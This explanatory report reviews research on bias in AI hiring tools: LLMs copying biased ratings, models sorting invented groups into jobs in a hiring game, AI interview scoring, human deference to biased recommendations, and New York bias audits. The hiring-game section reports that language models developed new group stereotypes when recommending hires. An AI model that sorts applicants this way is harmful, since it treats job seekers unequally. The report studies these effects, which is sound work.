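No published experiment appears to have given a language model a biased manager's ratings and measured how much of the bias the model adopted. This gap is surprising, since a few rated examples are an easy way to give a model a manager's preferences.

The closest evidence concerns job descriptions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi, which found that postings in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this gendered framing when it evaluated candidates. The paper also cites Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. Both findings can be true if models generally favour women but the wording of a particular posting can outweigh that preference.

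Most of the method needed for the missing experiment already exists. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, built profiles with every combination of a set of features and estimated how much weight a model gave each one. This is policy capturing applied to a model instead of a human judge. The model gave weight to skills and experience, as it should, but it also gave some features more weight than their value for the match justified. The researchers explain how to run the same exercise on human recruiters and compare the weights.

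To measure how much of a manager's bias a model adopts, a researcher could write two prompts that contain the same résumés but different ratings. The first prompt would use fair ratings, and the second would take 2 points off every applicant with a career gap. Suppose the model then scores new applicants with a gap lower than similar applicants without one, by 0.1 points under the fair prompt and 1.3 points under the biased one. It has adopted 1.2 of the manager's 2 points, or 60%. Varying the number of examples would show how quickly the model adopts the bias. Adding an instruction to ignore career gaps would show whether the manager or the vendor can easily undo it.

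### Stereotypes from lucky early hires

A model can also pick up a preference while it is being used, even if no one involved has a preference for it to learn. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago (2025), uses a game that psychologists had played with human participants. The player advises the mayor of an invented city on 40 hires. Each round has one vacancy and an applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one, learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if it did. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the player doesn't know this.

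Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group's hires were in one class of job. Their index is 2 minus the average entropy of each group's hires, where entropy measures how evenly the hires are spread. It runs from 0, when every group is spread evenly over the four classes, to 2, when each group is hired into only one class. A group scores 0.64 if seven of its ten hires are in one class and one is in each of the others, and 1.53 if nine are in one class and one is in another.

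| Who assigned the jobs | Index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning before answering | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Which group got which jobs varied from run to run, so the invented names were probably not the cause. A simpler explanation is that the models kept recommending whichever group had already succeeded in a job. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, which happens nine times out of ten, the model recommends another Tufa doctor and gets no evidence that a Weki would have done equally well. Newer and larger models did this more. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times Claude 3 Haiku's, even though newer models tend to do better on standard bias tests that ask one question at a time.

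The game exaggerates the danger in two ways. Repeating a successful choice loses no points when everyone is equally good, so it was not a bad strategy under the game's rules. The models were also given no information about the applicants except their group. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced sorting by ethnic group in most models. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape reduced it less. A real résumé contains much more information, though some models still relied on group when given better information.

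Telling the models to be fair helped somewhat, but rewarding variety worked far better. In that version, the mayor added a bonus of 1 point for the first hire from a group in a type of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on. Nearly every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would. The bonus worked for much the same reason that the uncertainty bonus in *Hiring as Exploration* brought in unfamiliar applicants. If the groups really did differ in their chances of success, the bonus could reduce the number of good hires.

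The important condition for a screening tool is that the model sees the results of its earlier recommendations. A recruiter provides this kind of feedback by working through applicants in one long conversation, accepting some suggestions and rejecting others. The feedback in the game was purely random. A manager's approvals could also contain a consistent prejudice, which should be easier for a model to pick up, although Wu and colleagues did not test this.

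### An AI tool and recruiters score the same interviews

Swap tests can show that a model treats identical people differently, but not whether it picks better people than a recruiter would. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, the Monash University working paper on recorded interviews, offers rare evidence on that question. Its AI tool was a commercial scoring model built on RoBERTa, not a prompted chatbot, and was fitted to more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. HireVue describes its own models in much the same way.

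The team advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. It invited most of the applicants to a recorded interview with five questions, but only 40% completed it. In a comparison group that just had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. The comparison of scores therefore covers 1,019 people who completed the interview.

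Four professional recruiters watched or listened to the interviews, and the AI tool scored the transcripts on the same criteria. The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 below, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level. The tool scored under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.19 standard deviations above everyone else, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 below.

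Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the tool's. The tool therefore put men in its top quarter at about 0.65 times the rate of women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The recruiters put women in their top quarter at about 0.84 times the rate of men, which would pass. These figures pool three jobs, and a proper check would treat each separately. They also can't show which list was fairer, because the women may have given better answers.

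The model was fitted to human ratings, so this disagreement with human raters is odd. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with the recruiters' scores, while the recruiters' scores for a sample of 100 applicants had a correlation of 0.66 with one another. Perhaps the experts who supplied the training data had different standards from the recruiters. The recruiters could also see or hear the applicants, and the model could not. If the tool is HireVue's, its developer also penalised gaps between groups during training. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

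About a year later, the team looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. About 44% of these had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. Among applicants who had been unemployed, the differences in the chance of finding work were 7.9 points for the AI score and 1.2 points for the recruiters' score. When both scores were included in the same statistical model, the recruiters' score added almost no predictive power.

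The evidence that the tool outperformed the recruiters is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. For the two employment outcomes, the difference between them is significant only at the 10% level. The difference is clearer for holding a senior job title, but seniority partly reflects a career that began long before the interview. The tool's scores explained only 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%.

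The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the recruiters, because most applicants had only one human score and averaging several would reduce noise. Recruiters' scores had a correlation of 0.66 with each other, so averaging four scores should raise the correlation with later employment by about 16%, from 0.08 to 0.09. The tool's correlation was 0.14, so noise between recruiters doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. The team found other weaknesses in the human scores. A recruiter's score for the first answer strongly predicted the scores for the other four, and scores drifted upwards over the day.

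### What these tests can't show about products

The swap tests used researchers' prompts, and a vendor's product may behave differently. The vendor may delete names, supply a detailed scoring guide, use another version of the model or set a stricter cutoff. Karvonen and Marks found that changes of this size could create or remove a gap, and they acknowledge that their own scenarios mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026, so an employer can't assume their figures apply to a later one.

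Some products use a model trained for hiring rather than a prompted general model. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), a vendor compares general language models with its own matching model, which it trained on real hiring data. The vendor argues that fair hiring doesn't require giving up accuracy. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but results for ChatGPT still don't necessarily apply to a specialised tool, or vice versa.

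A product can also pass a name-swap test and still have an adverse impact, for example if it rejects everyone with a career gap and accepts half of the other applicants. If 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap, it accepts 35% of women and 45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found signals inside language models that affect hiring rates and differ between demographic groups, even when the hiring decisions do not directly show the difference. A different prompt might make such a difference appear in the decisions.

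An employer can fix part of this by running swap tests on its own prompt, with its own past résumés, each time the supplier changes the model. Swap tests don't measure validity, which the employer could investigate by following Bana's advice to let some applicants through at random.

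## What hiring managers do with a shortlist

A language model can score a résumé without learning anything from the employer, but someone still has to tell it what to look for, and someone usually chooses from the list it returns. A manager's preferences can affect hiring at either point, even if the model is unbiased. Employers often describe the person who makes the final choice as a safeguard against biased software. The few studies that have tracked candidates after the software screened them have produced conflicting evidence on whether this safeguard works.

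### How an employer's wishes become a search

Barcelona Activa, the economic development agency of Barcelona's city council, finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each of which pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The audit divides the process into seven stages:

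1. An employer sends in a vacancy, with the qualifications, skills, hours and pay.
2. The agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst, who handles it alone.
3. The analyst translates the employer's requirements into search filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue and chooses how to order the results.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews these profiles and picks a shortlist.
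7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides whom to hire.

An employer's preferences enter at the first stage and become filters and keywords at the third. Suppose an employer asks for "a dynamic junior colleague" to work in reception. One analyst might search for reception experience and ignore the rest. Another might set a maximum age of 35, since TalentClue offers both age and sex as filters. A qualified 50-year-old would not appear in the results, however fairly TalentClue ranked everyone else. The analyst could get much the same effect with a keyword that is a proxy for age, such as "recent graduate".

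The audit establishes that analysts could screen people by sex and age, but not that they did. Nobody can check how often this happened, because the agency kept no record of the filters and keywords its analysts used, the profiles a search left out, or the reasons for choosing one candidate over another. An age filter can also have a legitimate purpose, such as filling a post in a scheme for young workers.

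### Near parity overall, with gaps underneath

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. As with pymetrics, the combined figure hid larger gaps:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
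| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work, but worse in full-time and better-paid jobs. The widest gender gap was in real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, an impact ratio of about 0.46. The ratios for the four age groups, from youngest to oldest, are 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, so only the oldest group stands out, although Galdón-Clavell writes that the gender gap widens with age.

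Some of the figures for smaller groups are much less certain. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 10 of 285 records (3.51%), compared with about 34 if they had shortlisted them at the same rate as men. The shortlisting rate was 10.27% for Spanish candidates and 6.48% for candidates from outside the EU. The audit reports that there were 242 candidates in the non-EU group and that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. That would be about a fifth of one person, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

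The near parity among hires may also be unreliable, because the agency does not systematically collect results after it hands over a shortlist. Employers may have offset the gap at the shortlisting stage by hiring shortlisted women at a higher rate than shortlisted men, or the records may be missing many hires.

### What the audit can't explain

These gaps could have come from the people in the pool, TalentClue's ranking or the analysts' choices, and the data are not enough to separate these causes. TalentClue did not show the agency or the auditor how it matches and ranks candidates, or the results of any fairness tests it had run. The data also do not cover skills or work experience. If more of the men matched to mid-salary jobs had the experience employers asked for, an unbiased analyst would have shortlisted more men. Sex is missing from 24% of the records.

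No candidates aged 55 or over appear at any stage, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Prejudiced searches alone are unlikely to have produced zero over five years, particularly among people who had only registered. A registration rule that excluded older people, or a data-preparation step that removed them, seems more likely, and Galdón-Clavell lists both as possibilities. An impact ratio cannot reveal this problem, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

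The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, which would have narrowed the gap even if women's relative chances had stayed the same. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio (women's rate divided by men's) was about 0.69 in 2017. At that ratio, the 2022 gap would have been about 3.3 points. The actual gap was less than half of that, and the ratio had risen to about 0.87, so women's relative chances did improve, though we don't know why.

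Galdón-Clavell wrote the paper at Eticas.ai, the auditing firm whose method it applies. An EU research grant funded the work, and the agency cooperated. The paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell. That possible commercial interest is relevant to the paper's argument that periodic audits are not enough, but it doesn't make the selection rates wrong.

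### Why a balanced shortlist may not balance the hires

An employer could respond to gaps like these by requiring equal numbers of men and women on every shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that this works poorly when the tool selects for the same qualities the hiring manager looks for.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, and both groups have the same spread of ability. The tool shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. If the manager ranks people exactly as the tool does, the manager will hire the ten highest scorers overall, on average seven men and three women, the same as without the balanced shortlist. An ordinary shortlist of 20 would have included about six women. The balanced shortlist has four more because the tool lowered its cutoff for women, and the manager will also rank those four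 at the bottom.

If the manager's criteria are unrelated to the tool's, the women's lower scores don't predict how the manager will judge them. All 20 people have the same chance of being hired, so on average the manager hires five men and five women.

Real managers fall somewhere in between. Suppose a large pool has the same proportions and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.43. Women would be about 45% of hires if the manager hired half the shortlist, and about 41% if the manager hired a tenth of it.

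The manager in this example is not prejudiced, so a fall in women's share from 50% of the shortlist to 41% of hires doesn't show that managers are biased against women. HR Reporter's *‘AI is just a mirror of our bias’*, a trade-press article about the study, explains the fall by saying a biased human decision can cancel out the effect of the shortlist. That can happen, but the study's main calculation assumes it doesn't.

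To estimate the effect in practice, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of 799,108 applicants to 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. A typical job had 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the initial screening and about seven got past the first interview. The researchers trained one model to predict the screening decisions and another to predict the managers' decisions, then calculated the correlation between the two models' scores. Finally, they simulated a balanced shortlist for jobs where women were less than half of the applicants:

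| Type of job | Correlation between screening and manager scores | Women among applicants | Women among finalists after a balanced shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 45% |
| Legal and public relations | 0.35 | 35% | 44% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 46% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 41% |

They call the overall improvement modest, but ten percentage points is a large change for such a simple rule. In engineering, the share of women among finalists would rise by more than half.

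The researchers also say that the policy's success varies between jobs mainly because the correlation does. The table gives little support for this. Finance has the highest correlation and legal work one of the lowest, yet both start with 35% women and end with nearly the same share. Engineering ends with fewer women mostly because it starts with fewer. In the study's regression across 254 jobs, a correlation 0.1 above average is associated with a share of women only about 1.1 percentage points lower. The researchers also appear to have calculated each job's share of women from their own theoretical model, so the regression isn't independent evidence.

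The simulation may also understate how well balanced shortlists work. Both models use only résumés and job descriptions, but a manager who interviews someone learns things that aren't on the résumé, so the manager's judgement is less similar to the tool's score than the study's correlation suggests. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that managers don't change their behaviour when they know the shortlist is balanced. Some might think that the women on it are less qualified.

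### A tool that disagrees with the manager

Parasurama and Ipeirotis point out that training a tool on the manager's own evaluations makes its scores correlate as closely as possible with the manager's, which weakens the effect of a balanced shortlist. It can also lower the quality of the hires. If the tool and the manager both overrate people from famous companies, the interview won't correct the tool's mistake. A tool that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes gives the employer a second opinion. Equal accuracy matters because a tool that scored people at random would also disagree with the manager.

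The researchers propose a tool that picks equal numbers of men and women, choosing groups the manager is likely to rate similarly. In simulations, this produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. But the companies' records didn't measure how good anyone was at the job, so the researchers generated the quality scores themselves under different assumptions.

A vendor may find such a tool hard to sell because hiring managers often expect software to reproduce their own decisions. This tool would be designed to select some people they might overlook. In the United States, using a lower cutoff for women might also conflict with the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by group.

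### How closely people follow biased recommendations

The tool can also influence the manager. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 online participants in the United States. (Wilson also co-wrote the 2024 test of language models with Caliskan, but did not work on the pymetrics audit.) For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

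Participants first chose without any help, then with simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral. Others had a moderate racial bias, based on how three real language models ranked résumés, or an extreme one. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
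|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Without recommendations, they had no significant racial preference, so the bias came from the AI. Even participants who said the recommendations were poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates.

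Before choosing, some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, like those used in workplace bias training. They appeared to favour candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result is therefore only weak evidence that such training would reduce bias.

Recruiters would probably defer to a tool less than the participants in this experiment did. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject a recommendation. They were also not hiring for a real employer, and in 15% of the original trials they picked the unqualified candidate. Still, people screening résumés often have very little time to choose between two similar applicants, which is when a small bias in the tool can decide who gets an interview.

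### A proportionate list and a less diverse result

*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compared traditional and algorithmic hiring at one of Sweden's largest food retailers while it was introducing the new system. The company wanted a more diverse workforce, but algorithmic recruitment made it less diverse. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, not to bias in the algorithm, so the bias seems to have come from the people using the shortlist.

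Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, based on an interview with Bursell, gives more detail. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about the basic requirements and took a personality test and sometimes a problem-solving test. An algorithm then produced a list of qualified candidates. People with non-European-sounding names did as well on the tests as everyone else and were proportionately represented on the list. Recruiters then rejected a disproportionate number of them, but invited women in proportion to their numbers on the list.

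Testing the software alone would miss this. Suppose 100 people apply, 30 of them with non-European-sounding names. The algorithm selects six of those 30 and 14 of the other 70, an impact ratio of 1.0. The recruiter then interviews two of the six and eight of the 14, a ratio of 0.58. The vendor could correctly say that its tool passed the four-fifths rule, even though applicants with non-European-sounding names were much less likely to be interviewed.

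When recruiters ran the whole process themselves, the result was more diverse than when they chose from the algorithm's list, so the findings don't mean that recruiters were simply more prejudiced than the software. The study doesn't establish why this happened. Bursell suggests that recruiters may have their own ways of creating diversity in the traditional process, even if these are not the most meritocratic. If so, the algorithm may have taken over the stage at which they did this.

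### Recruiters who made the list fairer

The best evidence for human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 searches in which Jobindex recruiters looked for people to contact about a job. An AI tool suggested 100 candidates at the start of each search. The recruiter could use the suggestions and then search manually, or ignore them.

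The study measured how likely recruiters were to contact women in the database, compared with men. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when they ignored the suggestions and 0.85 when they used both the suggestions and manual search. Recruiters who checked the AI's list contacted women from it at 0.79 times the rate for men, and when they went on to search manually, the ratio for the people they added was 0.88.

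Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers conclude that looking at the suggestions first improves the later search. This may be true, but recruiters chose when to use the AI. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters checked them, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. Recruiters may therefore have used the AI more often for jobs in which women were easier to find, which could explain some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

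The ratios compare women and men across the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone treated women unfairly. But the improvement on the AI's list is harder to explain this way, because recruiters were choosing from the same suggestions.

Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex from its recruiters, while recruiters in Sweden could see names and participants in the American experiment could see signs of race. This difference may matter, because people might be better at correcting a tool's bias when they can't act on their own bias, or when the list doesn't make each candidate's group obvious. The studies differ in too many other ways to test this. For example, the Danish study measured gender and the American one race.

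### Whether a human decision is a safeguard

Human review is already the norm. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it. Wendy Cukier, a professor of strategy at Toronto Metropolitan University, told HR Reporter, "You also always have to have a human in the loop." The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, but the EU has postponed the deadline for complying with its high-risk rules to December 2027.

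As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, people who review a shortlist legally have to protect applicants' fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate results. To recognise a biased decision, they would need to know what the unbiased one would have been. They also can't rely only on the vendor's fairness statistics, because European courts have tended to judge discrimination more by context than by numbers.

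A reviewer who sees only one shortlist at a time is unlikely to notice a typical disparity. In Barcelona's mid-salary jobs, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take records of about 3,000 women and 3,000 men, so an analyst could handle vacancies for months without noticing it. The agency also didn't keep the records of searches and rejected profiles needed to trace the cause.

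Reviewers may also pay less attention as the software gets better. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

An applicant who is told that a human makes the final decision learns who is responsible, but not whether the decision will be fair. Reviewers copied the tool's bias in the American experiment, reduced it in Denmark, and introduced a disparity in Sweden that the tool's list did not have.

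An employer can find out which of these is happening by recording each search, the people it leaves out and the people the reviewer picks, then comparing impact ratios before and after the review. Suppose the tool's list has a ratio of 0.75. If the ratio from application to interview is still 0.75, the reviewers are passing the disparity on, and if it is 0.90, they are correcting part of it. The employer could also hide the recommendations for a random sample of vacancies to see how the same reviewers choose without them.

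## What New York City's required bias audits measure

Employers rarely publish the selection rates they calculate for their own hiring. New York City was the first place to require some of them to. Under Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use certain screening tools unless an independent auditor has calculated impact ratios within the past year. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum for them. Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them.

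### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to one, and employment agencies in the city. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which produce a score, label, recommendation or ranking using inputs and weights that a computer at least partly chooses. A points system with weights that a person sets by hand is exempt, even if they are discriminatory. The St George's program, whose rules Franglen adjusted himself, might therefore not have needed an audit.

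Coverage also depends on how much the employer relies on the tool. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if the employer uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a match score 40% of the weight, and experience and a recruiter's opinion 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer using the same score would not need one if it weighted all three equally.

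Searches for people who haven't applied are also exempt, according to the department's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). So searches like those at Jobindex and Barcelona Activa would not need an audit in New York.

A covered employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or license auditors.

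### Two ways to calculate the ratio

If a tool passes or rejects people, or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median for everyone in the data. The auditor then turns these rates into impact ratios, separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

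The city's example of a scoring tool rates applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of 16 Hispanic men (75%) score above the median, compared with three of 12 Asian women (25%), which gives a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The auditor would not have to find out what "culture fit" meant or whose idea of it the tool had learned.

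### Morgan Stanley's audit of Eightfold

Morgan Stanley uses Eightfold's match score, which runs from 0.5 to 5. The bank hired the consulting firm BLDS, through its outside lawyers, to audit the tool. BLDS's *Bias Audit of Morgan Stanley's Use of Eightfold Model for Scoring Applicants* (2025) covers 956,931 applications from June 2024 to May 2025. The table shows the main results, with the highest and lowest of the combined categories at the bottom:

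| Group | Applications | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 591,846 | 36.7% | 1.000 |
| Women | 321,384 | 35.4% | 0.963 |
| Asian | 249,627 | 38.4% | 1.000 |
| Two or more races | 16,874 | 37.7% | 0.980 |
| Hispanic | 44,480 | 36.8% | 0.958 |
| Black | 50,312 | 36.1% | 0.939 |
| White | 145,705 | 35.6% | 0.926 |
| Asian men | 147,239 | 39.3% | 1.000 |
| White women | 42,068 | 34.1% | 0.869 |

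Only about 36% of Morgan Stanley's applications scored above the median, rather than half, because at least 14% must have scored exactly the median. Another audit of the product, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), describes scores in half-point steps.

When several people score exactly the median, the audit result can depend on whether they are counted. Suppose 36% of group A score above the median and 14% score exactly the median, while the figures for group B are 30% and 20%. Counting only people above the median, as the rule requires, gives a ratio of 0.83. Including those at the median gives 1.0. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* page, which summarises the vendor's own 2026 audit, describes the second method. Eightfold ran the tests for that audit itself.

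BLDS left out the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, as the rule allows for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It explained that a tiny group could otherwise become the standard for judging everyone else. That is a good reason not to use these groups as the standard, but it doesn't justify omitting their own ratios. Readers can calculate those from the scoring rates BLDS published. Native American or Alaska Native women scored above the median in 31.0% of 525 applications, which gives a ratio of 0.79. With so few applications, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 0.69 and 0.89. Still, the audit's statement that every ratio was above 0.80 is true only of the groups it included.

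Race is unknown for 447,496 applications, or 47%. The missing data matter less than that share suggests, because the figures by sex include most of those applications. Comparing the figures by sex with those by race shows that about 35% of the applications with unknown race scored above the median, compared with 37% of the others. If a tenth of the applications with unknown race came from Black applicants, roughly the same share as among the others, fewer than 25% of that tenth would have to score above the median to bring the ratio for Black applicants below 0.8. This assumes that the rate for Asian applicants stays the same. Such a low rate is possible, but it would be much lower than the rate for any group in the data.

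Using the median as the cutoff is a more serious weakness, because an employer with almost a million applications can't interview everyone in the top half. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the rates in the table mean that White women's average score is about 0.14 standard deviations below Asian men's. At a cutoff that 10% of Asian men reach, only about 7.8% of White women would reach it, a ratio of 0.78. The tool would pass at the median but fail at a cutoff closer to the one recruiters might use.

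Part of that gap may come from the jobs people applied for. A group that mostly applies for jobs where everyone scores well will look favoured when the auditor uses one median for the whole company. BLDS considers a separate median for each job more accurate, and the lowest ratio rose to 0.924 when it used them. But it then combined the results for all the jobs, so the total could still hide a large gap at one job, as happened with pymetrics.

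### What the ratios leave out

The audit is good evidence that scores were similar around the median for men and women and for the larger racial groups. BLDS concludes more broadly that Morgan Stanley's use of the model "does not have a disparate impact on any protected group". But US law also protects people from discrimination based on age and disability, which Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to examine and BLDS did not test. An audit like this could not have settled the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

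The summary describes the model's inputs and outputs but not its target. It doesn't report whether people with high scores did better work, or whom the recruiters interviewed. Morgan Stanley considers the score one factor among several, so its choice of interviewees could be unbalanced even if the scores were perfectly balanced.

It is also hard to tell whose preferences an audit has measured. Gem sells a language-model ranking tool in which recruiters choose the criteria and their weights. In its 2024 audit of Gem, BABL AI calculated scoring rates from the resulting scores. Those rates depend on both the model and the choices of all those recruiters, so a good ratio doesn't show how the tool would treat applicants under a different recruiter's criteria.

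Some vendors tell applicants that an audit proves more than it does. pymetrics tells them in *Understanding Your Assessment* that its annual audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". The audit can satisfy one requirement of Local Law 144, but according to the city's guidance, employers still have to comply with federal, state and city discrimination law.

### Combining data from several employers

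An auditor can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the result if it contributed data or has never used the tool. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, and the rule sets no minimum for how much data each must contribute.

A ratio combined across employers can hide a large gap at one of them. If one employer contributed 1% of the data and had a ratio of 0.5, while the ratio at the other employers was 0.98, that employer could still post a combined ratio of 0.97 on its website.

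Combining data helps small employers, whose own figures would be mostly noise, but the reader needs to know how much of the data came from the employer being audited. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) often could not tell. For *Auditing the Audits*, they collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analyses.

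If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data, and the city sets no standard for how to create it. About 16% of the reports used test data. One audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so its results could reveal nothing about the tool. Auditors who use real data can leave out certain time periods as long as they disclose it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

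### How many employers publish an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices, of which 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

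The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They may not have used a covered tool, may have sent notices by email, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find it. An employer may have decided that its tool didn't count, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

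Some employers publish an audit without accepting that the law requires one. ConductorAI's *AEDT Bias Audit*, on Franklin Templeton's careers site, analyses a "Fit Score" for 3,064,538 candidates but takes no position on whether the law covers the score.

### Why most published ratios pass

Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), said that in their experience many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

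Employers have a reason to hold back bad results. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a posted ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 5 of those 40 and 30 of the other 60 publish their audits, only 14% of the published audits will show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all the audits.

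Factors other than withholding could also explain the high ratios. Many vendors adjust their models to meet the four-fifths rule before an audit, and the median cutoff and combined data each tend to produce higher ratios than a strict cutoff at a single employer would.

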